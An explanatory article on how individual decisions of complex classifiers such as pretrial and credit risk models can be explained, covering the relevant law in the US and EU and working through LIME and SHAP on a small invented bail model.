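# Explaining individual decisions of complex classifiers: when a simplified explanation is enough and when the model should not be used

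## What it means to explain one decision of a complex classifier

A classifier is a computer program that assigns a case to a category. For example, it might label a loan application "likely to default" or an arrested person "high risk". Lenders, police forces, courts and parole boards use classifiers to inform decisions about people. Some of these programs are simple enough that a clerk could work out their results by hand. Many are too complex for that, and when one contributes to a refused loan or a night in a cell, somebody usually wants to know why. Explaining the decision means giving that person a usefully short account of how the program got from the facts of the case to its result. The research field that develops such accounts is called explainable AI, or XAI.

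An explanation of one decision describes the program, not the world. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) draws this distinction. If a program gives people with a pending charge a higher risk score, "because of the pending charge" correctly explains the score, even if pending charges do nothing to make people miss court. An explanation can also be correct when the decision is a bad one.

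### From facts to a decision

A classifier takes as input a fixed list of recorded facts about a case, called features. It usually computes a number from these features, called the score, and puts the case in one of two categories depending on whether the score is above or below a cut-off, called the threshold.

The Public Safety Assessment, a tool that some American courts use before trial, scores defendants by public rules. According to APPR's *How the PSA Works*, a guide from an American pretrial-policy project, the tool uses nine features, including age at arrest, a pending charge and earlier missed court dates. Four of them contribute points to the score for failing to appear in court, and the total is converted to a scale from 1 to 6. A separate point count for violent crime produces a yes or no, called the "violence flag". Each local court system writes its own table matching scores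 to conditions of release, and the judge may depart from it. A full explanation of why a court held somebody therefore has to include the judge's reasons as well as how the tool reached its scores.

Anyone with the points tables can redo the sum. A model is interpretable, or a glass box, if people can follow it in this way from the features to each output.

### Why reading a complex model does not help

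Most classifiers that people want explained are of other kinds. One common kind, boosted trees, is built from decision trees. A decision tree is a flowchart of questions, such as whether a person has missed a court date and, if so, whether they are under 25, and each branch ends in an answer. A reader can trace a person's path through one tree. Boosted trees combine many small trees. The program fits each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones and adds up the results. A person therefore follows hundreds of paths, and no single path accounts for the output.

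*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) examines mathematically how hard it is for a computer to answer particular questions about a model, such as whether a given handful of features is enough to fix the output whatever the other features are. A computer can check this quickly for a single tree, but no method is quick for every collection of trees, under the standard assumption that P does not equal NP. Using only a few trees makes the check easier, but shrinking the individual trees does not. For linear models, which are weighted sums much like a points table, the check is already hard when just two are combined. These are worst-case results about computing time, so a particular collection of trees may be easier. They concern how hard it is to find an explanation, not how hard it is for a person to follow one.

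Custody officers at Durham Constabulary, in the north of England, used the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), a model built from decision trees, to help forecast whether an arrested person would offend again within two years. Oswald, Grace and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models*, report that its developers built it from about 104,000 custody events, with 34 features. The model had more than 4.2 million decision points, each depending on the ones before it in its tree. People HART rated as moderate risk could avoid prosecution by completing a rehabilitation programme, which was not open to people rated as high risk. The campaign group Fair Trials obtained figures on HART's use through a freedom-of-information request. According to its *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI*, HART made more than 22,000 assessments of 12,200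 people, and 3,292 of those assessments were high risk.

The force stopped using HART in September 2020. According to *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* (Thompson, 2022), the force said it stopped because of the resources needed to keep refining the model under proper legal and ethical oversight. By then, a two-year trial had found that the tool's three-way forecasts were accurate 53.8% of the time, compared with 52.2% for the officers' forecasts.

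Neural networks are harder to read than trees. A network passes the features through layers of small arithmetic units, each of which multiplies its inputs by fitted numbers, adds the results and applies a simple function to the total. Each step is simple, but a typical fitted number does not stand for anything a person would recognise, such as a missed court date, and a large network has millions or billions of them. The developer can hardly interpret them better than the public can. Anthropic can inspect every number in its own language models, but its interpretability team writes on its *Transformer Circuits Thread* that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

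The newest kind, the tabular foundation model, is a neural network for data in rows and columns, the form that court and credit records usually take. With older methods, a developer fits a model to past cases and then applies it to new ones. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) describes how these networks instead classify a new dataset without any training on it, passing over the whole table for each prediction. One such network, described in Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), has 53 million fitted numbers in its classification version, and its makers trained it only on artificial tables. The user gives it the past cases with their known outcomes, together with the new case. The network turns every row into a list of numbers, compares the new row with the old ones, and averages the known outcomes, giving the most weight to the rows it rates as most similar.

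That last step relies on similarity ratings that come out of all the layers before it, even though it sounds like something a judge could follow ("people like this one usually came back to court"). The score now also depends on every other person in the table. With a different set of past defendants, the same person can get a different score even if the network is unchanged.

Prior Labs names credit scoring among the uses of tabular prediction, and reports that over the past year these models have displaced boosted trees as the strongest predictors on standard benchmarks of small to medium size. *TabFM* (2026) introduces a newer model that leads a benchmark of 51 datasets among models run with their default settings, ahead of TabPFN-3. A lender or agency that chooses a model by benchmark rank alone will get one that nobody can understand by reading it.

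### Complexity and secrecy

People call complex classifiers black boxes, but the term has two meanings. Rudin uses it for a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary. COMPAS, a risk score that some US courts and parole boards use, is a black box in at least the second sense, because its owner keeps its workings secret.

Secrecy and complexity are separate obstacles to explaining a decision. Oswald and colleagues note that Durham could have published all 4.2 million decision points of HART, but that understanding them would still have taken a huge amount of time and effort. The Public Safety Assessment, by contrast, uses points tables that a schoolchild could follow. If its owners withheld those tables, a defendant could not see how the scores were calculated, and an order to disclose them would be a full remedy. For a large neural network, such an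 order would be almost no remedy.

### One decision or the whole model

A global explanation describes how a model treats cases in general, while a local explanation describes why it treated one case as it did. "People with a missed court date tend to score higher" is a global explanation, and it may be true of the model but have little to do with the score of the person asking. A local explanation of one defendant's score may not hold for the next defendant.

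Explanations also differ in where they come from. An interpretable model's own working explains its decision, whereas a complex model needs a separate procedure, run afterwards, to produce a post-hoc explanation. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes the local kind in general terms as the result of a procedure that takes the model and one case and returns a short object related to the model's behaviour at that case. The object may be a number for each feature, a rule that covers the case, or a nearby case that the model would have classified differently. It is meant to be much smaller than the model, and most of the difficulties arise from this difference in size.

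There is no fixed level of simplicity at which a model counts as interpretable, and Rudin holds that there can be no all-purpose definition of interpretability. Usually the developer constrains the form of the model, often by limiting it to a few features, on the grounds that people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. Most readers can interpret a points table with nine entries, while one with ninety might be interpretable to a statistician who has a few hours to study it.

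### Who asks, and why

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, argue that asking whether a system is interpretable makes no sense without specifying to whom. They sort the people around a system by role and work through bail as an example.

The defendant is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. A defendant may only be curious, but is more likely to want to challenge the result, for instance as discriminatory. A loan applicant is also a decision subject, but often wants to learn what to change so that the next application succeeds. The judge has to make the decision and answer for it, and wants to know whether this particular output deserves weight. If the defendant appeals, the defence lawyers become examiners, who inspect the system from outside, as auditors and regulators do. The company that wrote the software wants to find faults and improve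 performance. For that it needs to see the system's internals, which an explanation of one output does not supply.

Tomsett and colleagues also give a role to the earlier defendants whose records went into the system. Most models use those records only during fitting, but a tabular foundation model takes them as input for every new prediction.

These groups' interests can conflict. A lender may fear that applicants who understand the model too well will game it, and may therefore prefer to tell them less than they want to know. An explanation that suits the developer can also be useless to the defendant, so calling an explanation good means little without saying who it is for and why they need it.

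### A small model to check explanations against

Take an invented pre-trial model with three yes/no features. Let *a* be 1 if the person has missed an earlier court date, *b* be 1 if the person is under 25, and *c* be 1 if the person has a pending charge; otherwise each is 0. Each feature is true of half of all defendants, independently of the other two, so all eight combinations are equally common. The model computes

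score = 0.2 + 0.4*ab* + 0.2*c*

and flags the person for detention if the score is 0.45 or more. The product *ab* is 1 only when *a* and *b* are both 1.

| Missed court date (*a*) | Under 25 (*b*) | Pending charge (*c*) | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | no flag |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | no flag |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | no flag |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | no flag |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | no flag |
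| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | no flag |
| **1** | **1** | **0** | **0.6 (Sam)** | **flag** |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | flag |

Sam is under 25, has missed a court date and has no pending charge. The score is 0.2 + 0.4 + 0 = 0.6, and the model flags Sam.

The formula is short enough to understand without help so that anyone can check whether an explanation matches it. In this example, Sam and the judge see only the flag and perhaps a sentence or two of explanation, as they would if the formula had four million decision points.

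Even with a model this small, it is hard to explain a decision briefly. "Because Sam missed a court date" is true but incomplete, since the same missed date would have added nothing to the score of a 30-year-old. A pending charge always adds 0.2 to the score but never changes the flag, so it matters only if the question is about the score.

Günther and colleagues conjecture that a model can have useful local post-hoc explanations for every case only if it is already simple, and they prove one version of this for data in tables. If they are right, post-hoc explanations are least dependable for the models that people cannot read for themselves. What must a short answer to "why did the model flag Sam?" achieve, and what follows if no short answer achieves it?

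## Summaries of the main factors, and what the law asks for

A main-factor summary is a short list of the features that mattered most to a decision. It is the usual brief answer to a question like "why did the model flag Sam?", and Sam's might read "missed an earlier court date; under 25". American lenders have sent such lists to refused applicants since the 1970s, and much of the law on automated decisions requires one or would probably accept one.

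Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, examined what people have to supply when American law requires them to explain a decision. They concluded that an explanation should let an observer work out how far a particular input influenced or settled the result. To do that, it has to answer at least one of three questions:

- What were the main factors in the decision?
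- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?
- Why did two similar-looking cases get different decisions, or two different-looking cases the same one?

A main-factor summary lists what mattered most in a decision, but people easily read it as also showing what would change the decision. Doshi-Velez and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant who is told that income was the determining factor in a refusal. If the applicant's income then rises, they might reasonably expect to get the loan.

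### What "main" can mean

A feature might be a main factor because it contributed most to the score, because the decision would have been different without it, or because it was enough, alone or with other features, to determine the decision.

In Sam's case, all three meanings pick out the same two features, the missed court date and Sam's age. Together they added 0.4 to the score. Changing either one would have removed the flag. The two together were enough for the flag, whether or not Sam had a pending charge. The meanings still differ on what each feature did. For example, changing the missed date alone would have avoided the flag, but having missed a date was not enough to cause it.

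Another defendant is like Sam but also has a pending charge, which contributes 0.2 to a score of 0.8. A list based on contributions would include the charge, but if the prosecutor dropped it, the score would fall to 0.6 and the flag would stay. A defence lawyer who relied on that list might spend the week before the hearing on the charge, the one factor that could not affect the flag.

### How lenders turn a score into reasons

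Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an American lender that refuses credit must give the applicant an adverse-action notice that states the specific reasons or explains how to get them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to state the principal reasons. A statement that the applicant fell short of a qualifying score or failed to meet the lender's internal standards is not enough. The regulation does not specify how many reasons to give, but according to its official commentary, more than four are unlikely to be helpful.

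Lenders developed their method for points scorecards. A scorecard divides each feature into bands and assigns points to each band, and the lender approves applicants whose total reaches a pass mark. To explain a refusal, the lender compares the applicant's points on each feature with a benchmark, ranks the features by points lost, and reports the top few. Each feature has a numbered standard phrase, called a reason code, such as "balances too high compared with credit limits".

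The commentary describes two acceptable benchmarks. One is the average for applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other is the average for all applicants. A lender may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results. The choice can matter, as it does for this invented applicant, who scored 120 points when the pass mark was 170:

| Feature | Most points possible | Applicant's points | Points below those who just passed | Points below all applicants |
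|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 100 | 55 | 10 | 35 |
| Balances against credit limits | 60 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Length of credit history | 50 | 15 | 15 | 20 |
| Recent applications | 30 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| Time in current job | 20 | 15 | 0 | 0 |

A lender that gives two reasons would report balances and length of history under the first benchmark, but payment history and balances under the second.

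Neither list shows the applicant how to get the loan. A perfect payment history would add 45 points, for a total of 165, and the lender would still refuse. No other single feature could make up the difference. It took at least three features to guarantee the refusal. Payment history, balances and length of history were enough together, because full points on the other two features would have brought the total to only 140.

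Points lost are easy to calculate on a scorecard, because each feature has its own points, which do not depend on the other features. In a complex model a feature has no points of its own, so the lender first has to decide what "points lost" means. Even the invented pre-trial model allows more than one answer. One method keeps Sam's age and lack of a pending charge fixed and varies the missed court date as it varies among defendants generally. The average score is then 0.4, compared with Sam's 0.6, so the missed date seems to be worth 0.2. Another method starts with the average score for all defendants, which is also 0.4, and fixes only the missed date. The average rises to 0.5, so the missed date seems to be worth 0.1. The two methods would agree on a scorecard, but they disagree here because a missed date counts only for people under 25.

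Some lenders take their reason codes from SHAP, a feature-attribution method that resolves such disagreements by averaging over many comparisons. That is a reasonable choice, but the scorecard method doesn't require it.

The standard phrases can also be false when the model is complex. "Balances too high" suggests that lower balances would have helped, which is true on an ordinary scorecard. In a complex model, a lower balance might improve one applicant's score and worsen another's, depending on their other features. The lender would then have to check the direction of the effect for each applicant before using the phrase.

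### The credit rule against models that cannot give reasons

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that oversees consumer lending, confirmed in a press release that lenders must explain the specific reasons for a refusal even if they rely on complex algorithms (CFPB, 2022). The guidance itself, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), went further and barred lenders from using a complex algorithm if that means they cannot give specific and accurate reasons. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the circular covered models for which even the lender cannot accurately identify the reasons. In a second circular, CFPB (2023) concluded that lenders may not pick reasons from the checklist in Regulation B's sample forms if none of them accurately describes the actual reason.

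The bureau argued that the Act requires lenders to give reasons and makes no exception for complexity, so a lender that cannot comply while using a model has to stop using it. The bureau did not have to show that complex models were inaccurate or unfair.

How many models this ruled out depended on how accurate the reasons had to be. If a lender could just run SHAP and report the top four features, hardly any model would be too complex to use. A footnote in the 2022 circular warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must still be able to validate them, which might not be possible for less interpretable models. The circular did not describe a test that would count as validation.

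The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, according to its official list, *Withdrawn Guidance*, as part of a withdrawal of 67 documents. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* reports that the bureau described the withdrawal in its notice as "not necessarily final", but would not enforce or rely on the documents during its review. The withdrawal does not change the Act or Regulation B, which still require specific principal reasons, so a court could reach the bureau's 2022 conclusion from the law itself.

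### The European right to an explanation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers far more than credit. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

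Lawyers argued for years about whether that phrase gave people a right to an explanation of decisions about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that it does. The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that indicated very good credit standing, which is hard to reconcile with the refusal.

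An Austrian court held that the company had not explained enough, but the Vienna authority responsible for enforcing that ruling declined to demand more. CK sued again, and the Vienna court hearing her case appointed an expert. The expert thought CK should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data got the same value. The expert also wanted the company to disclose scores it had calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information.

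The Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, because its main purpose was to let her give her view and contest the decision, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The company had to explain the calculation even if it was complex.

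This would rule out answering a question about HART, Durham's police model, by handing over its 4.2 million decision points, if the GDPR applied to it. But it doesn't settle what a short explanation has to contain. The Court said that CK should be able to understand which of her personal data the system had used. It also suggested that the Vienna court could find it enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Telling her that would answer the second question of Doshi-Velez and colleagues, which a list of main factors would not answer.

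Trade secrets do not automatically entitle a company to withhold an explanation either. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or expose other people's data, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which balances the interests and decides what the person may see. An Austrian provision that generally denied access in such cases was incompatible with the GDPR.

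The words "solely automated" still limit these rights. In its 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that producing a score can itself count as the automated decision if a third party relies heavily on it. A decision can therefore fall under Article 22 even if a human signs off on the score.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR. The draft would restate Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, and would make it easier to refuse access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data. The second change could affect someone who wants an explanation to prepare a lawsuit unrelated to data protection.

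### Police and courts

The Law Enforcement Directive applies instead of the GDPR when police, prosecutors or criminal courts process data to investigate offences, prosecute them or carry out sentences. It takes effect through the laws that each member state passes to implement it. Article 11 prohibits solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect or significantly affect someone, unless the law authorises them and provides safeguards that include a right to human intervention. The directive's right of access does not include the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that the GDPR requires. The directive mentions an explanation of the decision only in a recital, which is part of the introductory text and creates no right by itself.

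Someone in CK's position therefore has a clearer right to learn why a phone company turned her down than a defendant like Sam has to learn why a model recommended detention.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act, passed in 2024, partly fills this gap. It gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision when an organisation bases a decision about them on the output of certain high-risk systems. These include credit scoring and police tools for assessing the risk that someone will reoffend. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, but it allows exceptions under other EU or national law.

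"The main elements of the decision" refers to the decision the organisation takes, not the model's output, although the phrase sounds like a main-factor summary. A court could give these elements by saying that it relied on a high risk score and the seriousness of the charge, without explaining the score.

The Act originally set Article 86 to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for the relevant high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest. The proposal would not postpone the chapter that contains Article 86, but it would postpone the rules on what counts as high-risk, so it was unclear when Article 86 would take effect in practice.

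American law mostly places the duty to explain on the judge. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that a judge must explain a criminal sentence so that the defendant can detect and challenge errors, while nobody can compel a jury to explain why it believed a witness. The judge can mention a risk score in the explanation without saying how the model produced it.

### New rules in Britain and the United States

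Britain has loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally allows organisations to make significant decisions by solely automated means, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. Its provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. Organisations must give people information about such decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act makes similar changes to the separate rules for police forces.

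In the United States, Colorado has gone furthest towards extending the credit rule to other fields. In May 2026 it replaced its 2024 AI law, which had never taken effect, with *Senate Bill 26-189*. The new law covers lending, jobs, housing, education, insurance, health care and essential government services, but does not list policing or criminal courts. If an automated system materially influences a decision against someone, the organisation has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. The law itself does not mention principal reasons.

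The Colorado Department of Law's August draft of its *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) adds that the notice must give the principal reasons specifically and accurately. Under the draft, an organisation that cannot explain those reasons accurately does not comply. The law firm Fisher Phillips concluded that employers will be unable to use a hiring tool if its vendor cannot produce the principal reasons behind an individual output. The federal bureau had withdrawn much the same rule for credit, and Colorado now proposes it for many more kinds of decision.

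However, the draft requires little detail in a reason. A notice is specific enough if it lists "the applicant's credit score and length of employment" as the basis for a decision, even if it doesn't show whether the length of employment was too short or how much either feature mattered.

The department issued a revised draft in October, so the August wording may change. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a submission from the US Chamber of Commerce, expected the final rules only shortly before the law starts on 1 January 2027. The Chamber, a business lobby, also objected to a requirement to show people their scores on request, arguing that someone could use the scores to work out how a model operates. But a person without the score has little to check an explanation against. The Vienna court doubted the company's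 account of CK's assessment because the score she had received did not fit the operator's refusal.

California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they apply only when a system substantially replaces human decision-making, whereas Colorado's law also covers tools that guide or assist a person. But Californians can ask how the system processed their information to produce its output, which is closer to the European right.

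### Whether the explanation has to match the model

An explanation has fidelity if it matches what the model actually computes, and several of these laws require fidelity in some form. The commentary on Regulation B requires a lender's reasons to accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored, and doesn't let the lender leave out a factor that was a principal reason. Colorado's August draft also requires accuracy. Under the GDPR, the requirement comes from the words "actually applied" in the judgment on CK's case. The Court of Justice of the European Union said that if the assessment behind the refusal differed from the one the company had described to her, the company had to explain how it reached the actual result. Article 86 of the AI Act requires explanations to be "clear and meaningful" but does not separately require accuracy.

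None of these laws specifies how to measure fidelity or how much is enough. Doshi-Velez and colleagues argued in 2017 that measuring it is feasible. They treat the explanation as a small model that makes predictions for the case and for slightly altered versions of it. An examiner can count how often these predictions agree with the system's. They called on policymakers to develop guidelines for ensuring that explanations are faithful, and suggested that a regulator could require a system to be explainable some proportion of the time, or only in certain contexts.

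Such a check requires access to the system, which a refused applicant normally does not have. The expert in CK's case tried to get around this by asking for other people's scores. The Court said that protected information of this kind should go to a regulator or court first. CK might therefore never see the evidence herself, and may have to rely on an official to find out whether the explanation is true.

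A legal duty of accuracy also cannot determine which factors were the main ones. One lender could tell the applicant in the table that the main factors were balances and length of credit history, while another lender using the same scorecard could name payment history and balances. Both would have reported their scores accurately, using methods that the commentary on Regulation B accepts.

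## Contributions: how much each feature added to the score

Feature attribution gives each feature a number for how much it contributed to one output. For Sam, it would give one number for the missed court date, another for age and a third for not having a pending charge. These numbers explain Sam's score of 0.6, but explaining the flag also requires comparing that score with the threshold of 0.45.

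The two main methods are LIME and SHAP. LIME fits a simple formula to the model's scores for cases like Sam's. SHAP uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

### LIME: a simple formula fitted near one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that the method only has to run the model and read its output, so it works the same way on boosted trees and neural networks. It has five steps:

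1. Make altered copies of the case. For a text, the program deletes words at random. For Sam, it would change some of the three features.
2. Run the model on every copy and record the scores.
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original. The weight is exp(−*D*²/*σ*²), where *D* is the distance from the original and *σ* is a width that the user chooses. With a small width, only very similar copies count for much.
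4. Fit a weighted sum of a few features to the recorded scores. The user sets the largest number of features allowed. The program selects them with the lasso, a form of regression that drops weak features, and then finds the coefficients with the smallest weighted squared error.
5. Read off the coefficients. A large positive one means that the feature raises the score of cases like this one.

The fitted formula is a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complex one, in this case only near the person who is asking.

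Sam's record has only eight possible versions, so the program can use all of them instead of a random sample. If they all get equal weight, the best-fitting formula is

score ≈ 0.1 + 0.2*a* + 0.2*b* + 0.2*c*

In the real model, a missed court date (*a*) adds 0.4 for people under 25 and nothing for everyone else. The two groups are equally common, so 0.2 is the best single figure. Age (*b*) gets 0.2 for the same reason, and a pending charge (*c*) gets 0.2 because it always adds that amount. The formula gives Sam a score of 0.5, slightly below the model's 0.6.

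Weighting by closeness changes the result. Suppose each changed feature divides a copy's weight by three. Three-quarters of the total weight then falls on copies under 25, like Sam, and the formula becomes −0.025 + 0.3*a* + 0.3*b* + 0.2*c*. A narrower width would bring the figure for the missed date closer to 0.4, its full effect at Sam's age. The width also affects which features appear. If the user allows only two features, equal weights leave a three-way tie, while weighting by closeness selects the missed date and age. LIME has no rule for choosing the width.

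With dozens of features, there are too many possible copies to list, so LIME has to sample them. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies to explain a model made of 1,000 trees, which took under three seconds on a laptop. They considered the method fairly robust to sampling noise because copies far from the original case get little weight. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. A user can check how much the sampling matters by running LIME several times on the same case and comparing the coefficients.

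Ribeiro and colleagues showed that even rough coefficients can be useful. They trained a classifier to distinguish messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it got 94% of unseen messages right. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. A developer can find this fault just by noticing an odd word near the top of the list. Sam needs more precise coefficients, because 0.2 for the missed date would support a different argument in court than 0.4.

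### SHAP: an average over every order

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which is based on the Shapley value. Lloyd Shapley proposed this value in 1953 for dividing what a group earns together among its members. In SHAP, the features are the group, and the amount to divide is the person's score minus the average score. For Sam, this is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.

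SHAP measures a feature's contribution by comparing scores with and without it. Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so SHAP averages the same model's scores over the values that the missing feature could have. To leave out Sam's age, for example, it scores Sam once as under 25 and once as older, then averages the two scores, since both age groups are equally common. One older method instead retrained the model on every subset of the features, which meant comparing scores from different models.

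| What stays fixed at Sam's value | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4 |
| Missed court date | 0.5 |
| Under 25 | 0.5 |
| No pending charge | 0.3 |
| Missed court date, under 25 | 0.7 |
| Missed court date, no pending charge | 0.4 |
| Under 25, no pending charge | 0.4 |
| All three | 0.6 |

The effect of fixing a feature depends on which others are already fixed. Fixing the missed date first raises the average from 0.4 to 0.5. Fixing it after age raises the average from 0.5 to 0.7. SHAP therefore goes through every order in which the features could be fixed, and averages the changes:

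| Order | Missed court date | Under 25 | No pending charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date, age, charge | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Date, charge, age | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Age, date, charge | +0.2 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Age, charge, date | +0.2 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Charge, date, age | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Charge, age, date | +0.2 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| **Average** | **+0.15** | **+0.15** | **−0.10** |

Adding the contributions to the average score gives 0.4 + 0.15 + 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.6. The two ways of adapting the scorecard method to this model gave the missed date contributions of 0.2 and 0.1. SHAP gives it 0.15, halfway between them, because the missed date comes after age in half of the orders and before it in the other half.

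LIME's coefficient for the pending charge was +0.2, and SHAP's contribution is −0.10. These figures are consistent because the coefficient is how much a charge would add to the score, while the contribution is the effect of Sam not having one, compared with a population in which half the people do. Someone who confuses the two could conclude that Sam was penalised for a charge that doesn't exist.

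The general formula for the contribution of feature *i* is

φ(*i*) = Σ [ |S|! (*d* − |S| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *v*(S ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of features that does not include *i*. Here *d* is the number of features, |S| is the number of features in S, and *v*(S) is the average score when the features in S are fixed. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before *i*. With three features, this share is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S has one member, and 1/3 when S has two. For Sam's missed date, the formula gives 1/3 × 0.1 + 1/6 × 0.2 + 1/6 × 0.1 + 1/3 × 0.2 = 0.15.

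### The conditions that lead to these numbers

Averaging over orders may seem arbitrary, but Shapley proved that it is the only rule that always meets four conditions, or axioms:

- The contributions add up to the whole amount to be divided.
- Two features that always make the same difference get the same contribution.
- A feature that never makes a difference gets zero.
- If a model is the sum of two smaller models, a feature's contribution is the sum of its contributions to the two.

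These conditions are enough to work out Sam's contributions without going through any orders. The invented model is the sum of 0.4*ab*, 0.2*c* and a constant. The first term averages 0.1 and is 0.4 for Sam, so the difference to divide is 0.3. The pending charge doesn't affect this term, and the missed date and age affect it in the same way, so each of those two gets 0.15. The second term averages 0.1 and is 0 for Sam. It depends only on the pending charge, which therefore gets the full −0.10.

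Lundberg and Lee reach the same rule from a slightly different set of conditions. One of these, consistency, requires that a feature's contribution not fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before in every comparison. They point out that LIME with its usual weights can violate consistency or give contributions that don't add up to the right total.

The condition about sums of models is the most disputed. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, quote a game theory textbook that calls it "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two". It suits models that are sums, but they show that it gives little information about products. For example, if a model multiplies two independent features that each average zero, values of 10 and 0.1 produce a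 score of 1, and SHAP gives each feature 0.5. It would give the same result if both values were 1.

### What SHAP does with combined effects

Sam's missed date raises the average score by 0.1 on its own, and so does Sam's age. Not having a charge lowers it by 0.1. Adding these to the average of 0.4 gives 0.5. The remaining 0.1 of Sam's score comes from the combination of the missed date and age, which statisticians call an interaction. SHAP assigns half of it to each of the two features, raising each contribution from 0.1 to 0.15.

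Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove that SHAP always divides an interaction evenly among the features involved, and that nobody can tell from the resulting values whether there was one. For example, a different model could compute

score = 0.3*a* + 0.3*b* + 0.2*c*

This model has no interactions. It has the same average as the original model, gives Sam the same score, and produces the same three contributions. But it would give 0.5 to a 30-year-old with a missed court date and a pending charge and flag them, while the original model gives that person 0.4 and does not flag them.

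The division can also give a contribution to a feature that has no effect on the person's score. Suppose a 30-year-old has missed a court date and has no pending charge. At that age a missed date makes no difference to the score, but SHAP gives it +0.05. This comes from the orders in which SHAP fixes the missed date before the person's age, when the comparison still includes people under 25. If a lawyer had the missed date removed from the record as an error, the score would not change.

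A feature that matters can also get a contribution of zero. Bordt and von Luxburg note that this can happen because the feature's interactions cancel out. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives a small decision tree where SHAP assigns zero to the only feature that matters.

One remedy is to report interactions separately. Bordt and von Luxburg define a family of explanations that do this for pairs of features, then groups of three, and so on. Sam's explanation would list +0.1 for the missed date, +0.1 for age, −0.1 for the lack of a charge and +0.1 for the combination of the first two, which describes the model correctly. But such explanations quickly become long. A model with 34 features, like Durham's HART, has 561 pairs and 5,984 groups of three. Interactions in larger groups are also hard to measure. In a test with an artificial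 model, Bordt and von Luxburg could detect an interaction among seven features, but estimating it precisely would have required too many samples to be practical.

### Filling in from everyone, or from similar people

The four conditions determine how to divide the score only after someone has decided what it means to leave a feature out. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) list several ways to leave a feature out and find that they give very different results. They argue that this makes the uniqueness proof meaningless for explaining models.

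Most of the argument is about two versions of SHAP. Interventional SHAP fills in a missing feature with values from the whole population. Conditional SHAP uses only values from people who share the person's fixed features. If only Sam's age is fixed, the interventional version uses the court records of all defendants, while the conditional version uses those of defendants under 25. The two versions agree when features are independent, as they are in the invented population, but real features are usually correlated.

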